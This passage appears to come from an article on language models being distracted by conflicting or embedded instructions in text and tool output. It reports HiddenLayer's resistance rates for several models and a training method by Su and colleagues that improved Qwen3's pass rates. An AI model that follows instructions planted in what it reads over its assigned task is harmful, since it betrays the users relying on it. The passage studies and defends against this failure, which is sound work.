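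Their term for the decline, an "inverse scaling law", is too broad for a pattern within one family. The leading commercial models generally did better on the same test, though none was fully reliable. In HiddenLayer's results, GPT-5 Mini resisted 86.8% of tool conflicts and the smaller GPT-5 Nano 53.6%, both with medium reasoning. Qwen3 235B came last in those results too, so its poor performance may be due more to its training than its size.

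Further training reduced the distraction. Su and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 2,000 examples, rewarding it for each criterion it met. Its pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% when the task and the text came in one message, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt. Its scores on two general instruction-following tests also rose slightly. They did not try the training on the largest model, which had the most room to improve.
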